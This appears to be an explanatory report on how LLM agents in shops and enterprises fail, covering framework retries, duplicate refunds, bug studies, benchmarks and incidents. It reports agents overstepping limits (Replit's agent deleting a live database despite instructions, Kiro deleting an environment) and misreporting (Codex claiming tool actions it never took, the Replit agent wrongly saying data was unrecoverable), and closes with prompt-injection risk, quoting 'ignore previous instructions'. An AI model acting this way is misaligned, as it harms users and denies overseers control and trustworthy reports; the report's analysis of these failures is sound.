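*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) collects real cases of many of these faults. In CrewAI, another agent framework, a model called a tool for questioning another agent but left out that agent's name. The framework filled the gap with Python's empty value and ran the tool anyway, so the user saw only a cryptic programming error. In Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, a model wrote a valid description of a code change that contained backticks. The command line treated the words between the backticks as a command and dropped them from the description.

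Some faults produce no error message. OpenAI's coding agent Codex told one user that it had started an application, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected a network request. It had no access to those tools, and its log contained no such calls. Another user's Codex session grew so long that the program replaced the conversation with a summary that didn't mention the files Codex had already edited. Codex then drew up a new plan as if it had just started.

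LangChain's optional summarisation can lose details. According to LangChain, by default it keeps the latest 20 messages and summarises the older ones, but it gives the summarising model at most 4,000 tokens of those older messages. Anything trimmed to meet that limit can't appear in the summary.

### How one error becomes the next step's input

Suppose the shop also runs a weekly workflow that decides which products to reorder.

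1. An agent searches for complaints about the kettle. The search index is down, and the tool returns an empty list instead of an error.
2. A model summarises the result as "no customers report cracks".
3. Another model reads the summary and the sales figures, and recommends buying 500 more kettles.
4. The program places the order.

The recommendation in step 3 follows from the false summary, so an employee who compared the two would approve it. The original result was an empty list, which is suspicious for a shop with 200,000 reviews, but the summary didn't mention that the list was empty.

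*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar failure, which it calls "false confidence", in a chain of agents that estimated the probability of an event. The later agents didn't check whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence, and the chain produced a confident estimate.

The shop can most easily catch the error where it starts. The search tool should return an error when the index is down and otherwise report how many reviews it searched. "No matches in 200,000 reviews" and "no matches in 0 reviews" would lead to different summaries. Checks on individual steps still won't catch every failure, because components that each work as designed can fail in combination. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) therefore argues that developers also have to check the system as a whole.

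### Why long workflows fail more often

If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and errors are independent and never repaired, a workflow of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. At 98% per step, a 10-step workflow succeeds 82% of the time, a 20-step workflow 67% and a 50-step workflow 36%. To complete 20 steps 95% of the time, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

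Real workflows can do better because agents repair some of their errors. If the model sees that an order number doesn't exist, it can ask the customer for the right one. An agent that got 98% of steps right at first and repaired half its errors would in effect succeed at 99% of steps, and would complete 20 steps 82% of the time.

Errors may also cluster in difficult requests. Suppose an agent never fails on nine out of ten requests but has a 20% chance of failing at each step of the tenth. It succeeds at 98% of steps on average and completes about 90% of 20-step workflows, but the failures all affect customers with difficult requests.

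Other workflows fail more often than the formula predicts, because one error can make the next more likely. Chen and colleagues point out that repeated failed attempts fill the model's context and affect its later work. A success rate measured in short conversations may also fall once a conversation is long enough for the program to summarise it. If the shop counts every step without an error message as a success, its 98% figure is already too high.

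### What the frameworks do when a step fails

LangChain's optional error-handling middleware sends a tool's error to the model as a message instead of stopping the agent. The model can then correct the arguments of a malformed call and try again. This approach is less suitable for a failed refund, which the model might ignore or misreport to the customer.

All three frameworks can also retry automatically if the developer turns this on. The table shows the default settings from LangChain's middleware documentation, LangChain's *Fault tolerance* (for LangGraph), and LlamaIndex's *Error handling*.

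| | LangChain tool call | LangGraph node | LlamaIndex step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts in total | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Wait before the first retry | About 1 second | About 0.5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Later waits | Double each time | Double each time | Stay at 5 seconds |
| What runs again | The tool call | The whole node | The whole step |
| After the last attempt | The model receives an error message | An error handler runs, or the workflow fails | An error handler runs, or the workflow fails |

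LlamaIndex's default retry policy covers any error, even one that another attempt can't fix, such as a bug in the developer's code. LangGraph's default policy skips many common programming errors, and for errors from popular web libraries, it retries only those with status codes in the 500s, which indicate a server fault. Services usually report a rate limit with code 429, so a LangGraph developer may have to add that case. LangChain's retries apply to every tool unless the developer lists particular ones, and the list should probably not include *issue_refund* until the shop has made repeated refunds safe.

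The frameworks limit loops in different ways too. LangGraph stops with an error when a workflow reaches its maximum number of steps, and LangChain advises developers who didn't expect so many steps to look for a cycle in their graph. LangChain also lets developers limit calls to a particular tool. Once the limit is reached, LangChain by default blocks further calls with an error message and lets the model continue, so the shop could allow one refund per customer message without ending the conversation. In LlamaIndex, an error handler can send work back to an earlier step, but by default the same chain of events can enter that handler only once.

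These settings don't help when a failure looks like a success. Model providers report a refusal as a normal response, so a LangChain agent's run ends as if it had succeeded. LangChain offers middleware that turns these refusals into errors, but it can't detect a refusal that the model writes as ordinary text.

### What runs again after a crash or a pause

LangGraph saves checkpoints only between rounds of nodes, so a workflow that resumes after a crash restarts the interrupted node from its first line.

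LangChain's *Durable execution* describes three modes for saving checkpoints, which determine how much progress a LangGraph workflow can recover after a crash. In "sync" mode, LangGraph saves each checkpoint before the next step starts. In "async" mode, it saves while the next step runs, which is faster but can lose a checkpoint in a crash. In "exit" mode, it saves only when the run finishes, fails or pauses, so a crash before then loses all progress since the run began.

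When a node resumes after a planned pause, it runs again from the start, as it does after a crash. Suppose a node emails the customer that staff are reviewing a refund, then pauses for an employee's approval. When the employee approves, the node sends the email a second time. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, Anthony asked on LangChain's forum whether a node could detect that it was resuming. The reply was that LangGraph has no supported way to do this.

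The developer can instead send the email from a separate node or from what LangGraph calls a task. LangGraph saves the result of each completed task and reuses it when the workflow resumes. If a crash interrupts a task, though, the whole task runs again.

Broad error handling can also prevent a workflow from pausing. LangGraph pauses a node by raising a special exception, and code that catches every exception will catch this one too. Depending on what that code does next, the workflow might then continue without the employee's decision.

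An approval can take days, and another employee may refund the customer by phone in the meantime. LangChain advises rereading prices, stock and policies after a long pause, before changing anything. The shop's workflow should also check for an existing refund.

### A refund that goes out twice

Suppose the payment service refunds a customer, but its reply reaches the shop too late and the refund tool reports a timeout. To the shop, this looks the same as a request that never arrived.

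If the shop makes 100,000 refunds and 1% go through but time out, retrying them without checking pays 1,000 customers twice. If 1% of those retries also go through but time out, ten customers get a third payment. At £25 per refund, the shop loses about £25,000.

The narrower *issue_refund* blocks a second refund for the same item, but this works only if the function has a record of the first. If it records a refund only after the payment service confirms it, a refund that times out leaves no record, and the function will allow the retry.

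The shop can solve this by sending an idempotency key with the request, a label that the payment service stores with the result. When another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the original result without paying again. A key made from the order and item numbers would be the same on every attempt, so the 1,000 timeouts would cause no duplicate refunds.

According to LangChain, this works only if the payment service honours the key and the program can reproduce the key from saved data. If the refund node generates a random key and then fails, LangGraph never saves that key, and the retry generates a new one. If no natural identifier is available, a developer can generate a random key in an earlier node and save it in "sync" mode before the refund starts.

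The model can also cause a duplicate by requesting the refund again. After LangChain's last automatic retry fails, the model receives an error message and may make a new call to *issue_refund*. If the developer built the key from the tool call's identifier, the new call would get a new key and the customer would be paid twice, even though both calls had the same order and item numbers.

Even with a good key, all three attempts may time out. LangChain advises treating the outcome as unknown and asking the provider for the payment's status. The tool should then return a message to the model that the shop is checking the refund. If it reported a failure instead, the model would probably tell the customer that the refund had failed, possibly after the money had arrived.

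Another approach is to try only once. In its documentation for long-running workflows, AWS recommends this for operations that charge a card or have another external effect that isn't safe to repeat, and recommends retries for operations that accept an idempotency key. Trying once would prevent all 1,000 duplicates at the shop, but customers whose requests never reached the payment service would get nothing until an employee found the failure.

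### Undoing half-finished work

Retries can't help if a later step fails permanently. Suppose a customer asks to exchange a cracked kettle for a more expensive one. The workflow reserves the new kettle and then tries to charge the £10 difference, but the customer's card has expired. The new kettle stays reserved, so nobody can buy it.

A compensating action reverses the effect of an earlier step, in this case by releasing the reservation. A saga is a workflow with a compensating action for each step. In LangGraph, an error handler can run the compensating action after the retries fail. LangGraph saves the details of the failure, so if the program crashes before the handler finishes, the handler can still use them.

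The developer has to write the compensation code, which undoes completed steps when a later one fails. In one of LangChain's code samples, a workflow reserves stock and then fails to take payment. The handler changes the workflow's status to "compensated" and moves to the final step, but it doesn't release the stock. The sample is only meant to show the mechanism, but if a developer copied it unchanged, the stock would stay reserved after a failed payment.

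Compensation can also do damage after a timeout. If the £10 charge did go through, releasing the kettle means the shop might sell it to someone else after the customer has paid for it. The handler should first check whether the payment succeeded. The handler may also fail or run twice, so releasing a reservation should be idempotent too.

Some actions can't be fully undone. The shop can send a correction after a mistaken email, but it can't take back the original, so it makes sense to send emails last, after the steps that are easier to undo.

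### Which bugs developers report

Retries and compensation deal with failures that the program detects. In *When Agents Fail*, Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) reviewed 4,341 posts and pieces of code and identified 1,268 cases with bugs from the programming forum Stack Overflow, the code-sharing site GitHub and the forums of Hugging Face, a platform for open models. The study covered seven frameworks, including LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Python and JavaScript versions of LangChain. On GitHub, the researchers excluded the framework makers' own projects to focus on bugs in agents rather than in the frameworks.

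| Effect of the bug | Stack Overflow | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 60.6% | 47.0% |
| Incorrect output | 16.6% | 14.9% |
| Task failed without any record of the failure | 1.6% | 5.6% |
| Agent didn't call a tool | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| Endless loop | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Unknown | 6.6% | 27.0% |

Many of these bugs had little to do with a model's judgement. Faulty program logic was the most common type, accounting for 22.6% of bugs on Stack Overflow and 30.2% on GitHub. Another large group involved the libraries that agents depend on, and conflicting versions or missing requirements caused about 62% of those bugs. LlamaIndex released more than 140 versions in 2024.

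Crashes are probably overrepresented, because a crash produces an error message that a developer can post on a forum. An agent that occasionally gives customers wrong information may run for months before anyone reports a bug.

In a July 2026 study, Chen and colleagues looked for bugs that depend on both a model's response and how the surrounding code handles it. They started with 32,373 reports from Codex, Gemini CLI, LangChain and CrewAI, and filtered out those that weren't about relevant bugs or had too little discussion. Two researchers read the remaining 3,037 reports and found 255 such bugs.

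| Symptom | Codex | Gemini CLI | LangChain | CrewAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent error | 56 | 33 | 5 | 14 | 108 |
| Crash | 2 | 23 | 37 | 9 | 71 |
| Error message instead of an answer | 6 | 14 | 2 | 12 | 34 |
| Retry loop | 11 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 33 |
| Hang | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Silent errors make up 42% of these bugs, a far larger share than in the study by Islam and colleagues. The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues left out problems such as missing packages, which usually cause crashes, and counted plausible wrong answers as silent errors. Islam and colleagues classified many of those answers as incorrect output.

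The same mistake by a model had different effects in different programs. When a model supplied unexpected arguments to a tool, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 cases. Gemini CLI often passed the error back to the model to try again, and 13 of its 29 cases became loops. For a refund, a crash may be better than a loop, because someone will notice it. When a model ignored an instruction, the surrounding code usually had nothing to detect, and 54 of those 67 bugs were silent.

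LangChain's many crashes may be partly due to how models used to return tool calls. In 18 of its 47 cases, the program crashed because the model's reply didn't match the format that LangChain's parser expected. This should happen less often now that models return tool calls in a separate field.

Users submitted code changes for 114 of these bugs, and maintainers accepted 43. The accepted fixes included checking arguments before running a tool, rejecting calls to nonexistent tools and stopping repeated actions. Maintainers explicitly blamed the model in only four of the cases where they didn't accept a change, and most of the rest ended without a clear decision about where the fix belonged. In just 19 of all 255 bugs, users wanted the surrounding code changed but developers blamed the model. In one of these, Codex had overwritten a user's edits, and the user suggested recording each file's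 version and checking it before every change. An OpenAI developer replied that the company had tried this and that the model needed to improve.

Neither study can tell a shop how often its agent will fail, because bug reports don't include the runs that worked.

### Failures in teams of agents

Splitting a task among several agents adds points where one agent's mistake can become another's input. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,642 execution records from seven multi-agent frameworks. Six experts read about 150 records to develop MAST, a list of 14 kinds of failure. OpenAI's o1 model then used the list to label the full collection.

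| Category | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is complete (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against the agent's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), guessing instead of asking (6.8%) |
| Verification | 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

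The percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of the failures found, not of the runs. In one failure, an agent responsible for a phone service had information about the required username format but didn't pass it to the agent supervising it. The supervisor didn't request it and kept trying to log in with the wrong username.

Adding an agent to check the work helps only if it checks what the task requires. ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software, produced a chess program that passed review because the code compiled, even though it didn't follow the rules of chess. When Cemri and colleagues added a check against the task's overall goal, ChatDev's success rate rose by 15.6%. Giving the chief executive agent the final say raised it by 9.4%. Both gains came without changing the model, which supports the researchers' view that much of the failure comes from how developers organise the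 agents.

These figures come from teams running models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mostly on coding and mathematics, so newer models may fail in different proportions. The labels are also imperfect. In a comparison with human experts, o1 found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and about 83% of the failures it reported were correct.

Faulty checking still matters with newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, an agent wrongly approved a result in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The gap was similar for two other models, but they made this mistake more often in both kinds of run. In the shop's reordering workflow, a checker that read only the summary would probably approve it too. It would have to repeat the search, or at least check how many reviews were searched, to find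 the fault.

MAST also fits some teams better than others, because its examples come from agents that share a workspace and a coordinator. A shop's agent might instead deal with a courier company's agent that keeps its own private records. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that several MAST failures, such as losing a shared conversation history, don't arise in that arrangement, but new ones do. For example, the shop's agent might refund a kettle that is still on its way because it never discovered that the courier's agent can trace missing parcels.

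## How reliably agents do business tasks

Benchmarks, unlike bug reports, can measure how often agents fail, at least on the tasks the benchmark designers chose. The public evidence on agents in actual use consists mostly of surveys, one well-documented trial in a shop, and a few incidents.

### Retail tasks and pass^k

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an online store with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent gets 15 tools, seven of which change the database, and a written policy on cancellations, returns and exchanges. A second language model plays the customer and explains the request over several messages.

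The researchers wrote 115 retail tasks, each with only one correct outcome. When the conversation ends, a program compares the store's database with that outcome and checks that the agent gave the customer any facts they needed. This grading is quick and objective, but it can pass a run that broke the rules. For example, the policy requires the agent to ask the customer to confirm before it processes a return, but if the agent skips this step, the database still matches the correct outcome.

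GPT-4o, the best model at the time, completed 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of a similar set for an airline. Yao and colleagues read 40 of its failed retail runs and attributed four to faulty instructions to the simulated customer. In just over half of the other 36, the agent gave a tool a wrong argument or gave the customer wrong information. In a quarter of the 36, it made the wrong decision under the store's rules. For example, the store allows only one exchange per order, but the agent exchanged one item before finding out that the customer wanted to exchange another, so it could not exchange the second. In most of the rest, it dealt with only part of the request.

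Removing the policy from the prompt lowered GPT-4o's retail score by only 4.4 percentage points, which suggests that the model succeeded mainly through common sense. Removing the airline's rules, which are less intuitive, lowered the airline score by 22.4 points. A shop with an unusual returns policy should therefore test its agent on that policy rather than rely on a good retail score.

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent would handle the same request correctly every time. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for this called pass^k, the chance that all *k* independent runs of a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If a task succeeded in *c* of *n* runs, they estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes:

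C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Suppose the agent handles a return correctly in six of eight runs. There are 28 ways to pick two of the eight runs, and in 15 of them both runs succeeded, so pass^2 for this task is 15/28, or 54%.

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a 43% chance (0.9^8) of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, which is its pass^8. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth has the same 90% average, but its pass^8 is 90%. GPT-4o averaged about 61% on retail tasks. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. The measured pass^8 was just under 25%, so some tasks were clearly much easier for it than others. That is still well below 61%, so it also sometimes failed on tasks that it could do.

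A customer normally makes a request once, so the shop can use the agent's average success rate to estimate how many customers it will let down. The pass^k metric helps show whether the same requests fail every time. If they do, the shop can identify them and send them to an employee. Random failures are harder to manage because the agent may fail on the same kind of return it handled correctly that morning.

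### Harder customer-service tests

The retail and airline results from 2024 are now out of date. Sierra, which developed τ-bench and sells customer-service agents, reports that the best reasoning models of early 2026 completed about 85% of the tasks in its older tests on the first try.

Some of the improvement may come from better tests. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* describes how the company corrected wrong answers and ambiguous instructions in the retail, airline and telecom tasks after audits by Amazon and others. Scores can also be too high. One agent's results were removed from the *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard in December 2025 because its prompt included examples from the test.

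Sierra's newer banking test is much harder. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) puts the bank's products, rules and procedures into 698 documents that the agent has to search. Some tools appear only in those documents, not in the agent's initial list. A typical task requires about 19 documents and nine or ten tool calls.

In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is open, so the agent has to request the higher limit first. Many agents instead followed the order in which the customer mentioned the requests. In another task, the bank's system shows that a dispute is still under review, but the customer claims that it has been approved and asks for the money. Many agents paid without checking the dispute's status again.

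When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks. Giving models all the necessary documents raised the best score only to 39.7%, so poor searching explains only part of the difficulty. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* later reported a score of 37.4% for GPT-5.5, which succeeded in all four runs on 20.6% of the tasks. Qwen3.8 Max has the highest score, 51.3%, in the *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a ranking continually updated by the independent company Artificial Analysis.

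The simulated customers probably caused few of the failures. Two annotators checked 194 conversations and found four in which the customer's behaviour could have prevented a correct agent from succeeding. But Shi, Zytek and colleagues acknowledge that simulated customers are clearer and more consistent than many real ones.

Agents that talk on the phone can also mishear customers. If an agent gets one letter of a name or an email address wrong, it may be unable to identify the customer, and the rest of the call will then fail. The best voice agent scored 67% on Sierra's older tasks in April 2026.

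### Salesforce's tests

Salesforce sells software for customer relationship management (CRM), which companies use to track customers, sales and complaints. In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) filled two Salesforce systems with invented data, one for a company that sells to businesses and one for a company that sells to consumers. They wrote 19 kinds of task, such as routing a complaint to the right team or checking whether a price quote followed company policy.

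People often quote two of this study's success rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 58% when the agent gets all the information at once and 35% when it has to ask for some of it. These rates come from different companies' data, and the drop is different when both are measured on the same company's data.

| Gemini 2.5 Pro's tasks | All information at once | Information over several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Company selling to businesses | 54.1% | 35.1% |
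| Company selling to consumers | 58.3% | 30.0% |

For a consumer business like the shop, agents' scores fell by nearly half when they had to ask questions. In nine of the 20 failed conversations that Huang and colleagues examined, the agent never obtained all the information it needed. Models that asked more questions generally did better.

Every model also refused less than 3% of users' requests for another customer's details or internal company information. After the researchers added instructions about confidentiality, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 24.2% of such requests when it received all the information at once, but its score on related customer-facing tasks fell from 38.8% to 33.1%. These models are now old, but the weakness shows why the shop limited *get_order* to the logged-in customer's orders.

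*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, December 2026), a different Salesforce test, covers recent models. It tested 16 systems on 555 tasks in nine business areas. An agent passes a task only if it meets every listed requirement, which can include making the right changes, giving the right answer and leaving other records alone. Scores ranged from 64.3% to 83.6%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest.

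Checking the database revealed errors that didn't show in the agent's reply. In one run, the agent charged a customer $15.50 twice. Its reply was satisfactory, and it had called the right tools in the right order, but the customer's loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155. Across all the systems, 650 of the 8,880 runs had a satisfactory reply but failed another requirement. A company that grades its agent by reading transcripts would probably have counted many of these as successes.

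Performance also varied a lot between areas. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 87 of the 95 retail tasks, or 92%. In customer support, the largest and hardest area, the 16 systems averaged 56%. The best there, Muse Glimmer 30B, completed 68% of tasks but ranked 12th overall.

Some tasks prohibited certain actions or changes. Agents respected the prohibitions in 91.2% of runs of these tasks but completed the whole task in only 66.8%. An agent can obey a prohibition by doing nothing, so a low rate of forbidden actions is weak evidence that customers got what they needed.

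Banerjee and colleagues repeated the whole test three times. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 tasks in the second round and 480 in the third, but in the third it failed 15 tasks it had passed in the second and passed 15 it had failed. The table compares its consistency with that of earlier agents. The fourth column shows what pass^k would be if every task were equally difficult.

| Agent and test | Runs per task (*k*) | Average success | Expected pass^k if all tasks were equally hard | Measured pass^k |
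|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, τ-bench retail | 8 | 61.2% | 2% | Under 25% |
| GPT-5.5, banking | 4 | 37.4% | 2% | 20.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, CRM-Agent-Bench | 3 | 85.5% | 63% | 78.2% |

In each case, failures cluster in certain tasks much more than they would by chance. That is encouraging for a shop that can recognise difficult requests and give them to staff, although some failures are still unpredictable.

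### The same model from 6% to 91%

A reliability figure depends at least as much on the test as on the model. GPT-5.5's results differ widely across five tests, including two more office tests and one on freelance work.

The easiest of the five tests is a 97-task CRM test that Salesforce used to evaluate its own model in *Salesforce Koa* (2026). GPT-5.5 completed 91% of the tasks and the much older GPT-4.1 completed 82%, so the test doesn't separate strong models from weak ones very well.

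*EmailBench* (2026) tests agents on corporate email and related office work. It reports that 54 of the 206 tasks may have required access that the agent lacked. This does not seem to explain the low scores, because GPT-5.5 did worse on the other 152 tasks, completing only 25.0% of them. About 94% of its tool calls ran successfully, so a company that monitored only tool errors would have thought the agent was doing well.

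The hardest test consists of freelance projects such as architectural drawings, animations and web applications. Human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that GPT-5.5 met this standard in 6.3% of projects and Claude Fable 5 in 15.8%. The best agent managed 2.5% when the test first came out.

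| Test | GPT-5.5's success rate |
|---|---|
| Salesforce's 97 CRM tasks | 91% |
| CRM-Agent-Bench | 81.3% |
| Sierra's banking tasks | 37.4% |
| EmailBench | 27.7% |
| Freelance projects | 6.3% |

The model's settings and the software around it differed between tests, so these differences aren't entirely due to the difficulty of the work. Published results put GPT-5.5's reliability at 91% in one test and 6% in another, and a shop couldn't use either figure alone to decide whether to let the model handle refunds.

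Newer models do better but still fail often on varied work. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a November test of website tasks, agents running GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each completed 62.3% of the tasks. The best score for business operations was 57.1%.

None of these figures is a failure rate for LangChain or LlamaIndex. Yao and colleagues used the models' built-in tool calling, Banerjee and colleagues built their own agent, and the leading agents in WebArena-Pro were the coding tools Codex and Claude Code. A simple LangChain agent would probably perform much like any other simple agent loop with the same model and tools, but these studies didn't test that.

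### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Most benchmarks consist of tasks that a program can grade, which excludes a lot of office work. The research group Epoch AI has tried to include such work by giving models tasks that its own employees do, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Employees judge the results as they would a colleague's work.

The first round in October gave 11 tasks to six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met an average of 65% of the grading criteria (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

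*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% in the November results, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

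This was a small test at one organisation, and Epoch's standard is probably higher than a shop would need to answer product questions. That standard matters more for agents that write reports or recommend purchases. An agent that ranks its own mediocre work above other work is also a poor reviewer of it, so a company that uses one model to both write and review work may miss many faults.

### What teams with deployed agents report

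Companies rarely publish their agents' failure rates, so researchers have to ask for them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, both conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results come from the interviews and the 86 survey responses about agents in production or pilot use. Not everyone answered every question.

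The survey found that these agents have little autonomy. Of 60 respondents, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. A banking task in Sierra's test can require 33 tool calls, so benchmarks may demand far more independence than many companies allow. In 16 of the 20 interviews, the team had defined the sequence of work in advance instead of letting the agent plan freely.

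Reliability was the most common difficulty. As their top development priority, 38% of respondents chose a category that combines reliability, robustness and the ability to handle more users, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. Teams said they focused on getting correct results first and relied on restrictions, such as read-only access, for much of their security.

Those restrictions help explain how agents with mediocre test scores can still be useful. One team's agent investigates faults in live systems but only writes reports, and engineers decide what to change. Just over half of the surveyed agents serve the company's own employees, who can spot and correct mistakes more easily than customers. People also check the output in 74% of the deployments whose teams described their evaluation methods, though only 31 did.

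These are survey answers, not measured error rates. Many participants came from the researchers' professional networks, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The sample also omits companies that tried agents and gave up, so it is a better guide to how surviving projects work than to whether a new one will succeed.

In Pan and colleagues' study, a quarter of survey respondents used LangChain or LangGraph, but 17 of the 20 interviewed teams had written their own agent code. Those teams wanted simpler code, a closer fit with company systems, or software that met their security rules. The study has no separate reliability results for LangChain users, so the preference for custom code isn't evidence that LangChain agents fail more often.

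LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* is based on a survey with 1,340 responses from November and December 2025. 57% of respondents had agents in production, and about a third named quality as the main barrier to deployment. Quality here includes accuracy, consistency, tone and following the company's guidelines. Response time came second, at 20%, but in companies with more than 2,000 employees, security came second, at 24.9%.

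LangChain sells tools for monitoring and testing agents, so it benefits if readers conclude that quality is a problem and monitoring is standard practice. Nearly two-thirds of respondents to its survey worked in technology, and half worked at companies with fewer than 100 people. The survey was also open to people who used other frameworks. Its findings on reliability match those of Pan and colleagues, which is useful because the two groups had different interests, but both relied on volunteers.

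In LangChain's survey, 22.8% of respondents with agents in production said they didn't evaluate those agents at all, so their companies would have no failure rates to publish.

### An agent that ran a shop

Anthropic's Project Vend gives a rare detailed account of an agent doing business with real customers. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves.

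Anthropic reported that the shop's value fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave staff a discount even though almost all its customers were staff. It turned down $100 for a $15 pack of soft drinks. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

Most of these were errors of judgement that no retry or error handler would catch. The invented account is an exception, because ordinary software could have supplied the right one. The kettle shop's narrower *issue_refund* does this by taking the card number from the order instead of from the model.

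Some of Claudius's losses came from customers who deliberately talked it into discounts. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that the business had become mostly profitable, and credited newer models, better tools, and procedures such as making the agent check prices and delivery times before giving a quote. One shop with unusually mischievous customers isn't enough to estimate a general failure rate, but the improvement fits what Pan and colleagues heard from companies that restrict their agents' freedom.

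### Two destructive mistakes

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then wrongly told him that the data couldn't be restored.

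Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company announced that it would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Separating the databases addresses the cause more directly, because an agent without access to the live database can't delete it, whereas Lemkin's instruction to stop was only text in the model's context that the agent could fail to follow.

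The second case is disputed. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than intended and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. It also said the interruption affected only a cost-viewing service in one region of China.

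The two explanations are compatible. Excessive permissions made the deletion possible, and by the newspaper's account, the agent chose to delete. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage. But most engineers would hesitate before deleting a live system, while an agent can decide to do it quickly and without hesitating, which makes a permission mistake more dangerous. AWS later required a second person to review access to live systems.

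LangChain has presented Replit's agent as an example of a product built on LangGraph. Neither Lemkin nor Replit blamed LangGraph in their accounts of the deletion, and the decisive fault was the agent's access to live data. Project Vend and the AWS interruption have no reported connection to LangChain or LlamaIndex.

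## Attacks on deployed commerce and enterprise agents

Neither the Replit deletion nor the AWS interruption involved an attacker. Deliberate attacks on working agents are harder to count, because a successful injection can leave the customer with an ordinary answer and the company with nothing to investigate. The rate of harm is easier to think about as a product of quantities that researchers can study separately:

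harmful outcomes = tasks × *R* × *I* × *O* × *D*

*R* is the share of tasks in which the agent reads text that a stranger could have written. *I* is the share of those tasks in which the text contains an injection. *O* is how often the model follows the injection, and *D* is how often the agent's permissions then allow damage.

Suppose the shop's agent handles 100,000 conversations a month and searches the reviews in half of them. If 40 in every million searches return a planted review, the agent reads about two a month. If the model follows the planted instructions 3% of the time and the agent's permissions allow damage in half of those cases, the shop can expect one harmful outcome roughly every three years.

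Now suppose an attacker writes a review to match customers' questions about cracked kettles, and 1,000 customers a month ask this shop such a question. With the same model and permissions, the shop can expect 15 harmful outcomes a month. An average over the whole web is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a shop that an attacker has targeted. Attackers also tend to choose agents with valuable permissions, so the four factors aren't independent.

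### How common injections are on the web

In a study published in April 2026, Khodayari and colleagues measured how often public web pages contain prompt injections. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". This sample covered 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts. They reviewed the matches, partly in groups, to discard pages that merely discussed prompt injection, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages at 285 hosts, or about eight affected pages per million.

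Site operators placed 80.6% of these injections, more than half of them in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but a browser doesn't display. Another 17.6% were in material that platforms host for others, such as job advertisements. Comments and other user posts, the category closest to a planted product review, accounted for only 220 injections on 127 pages, or roughly one page in nine million.

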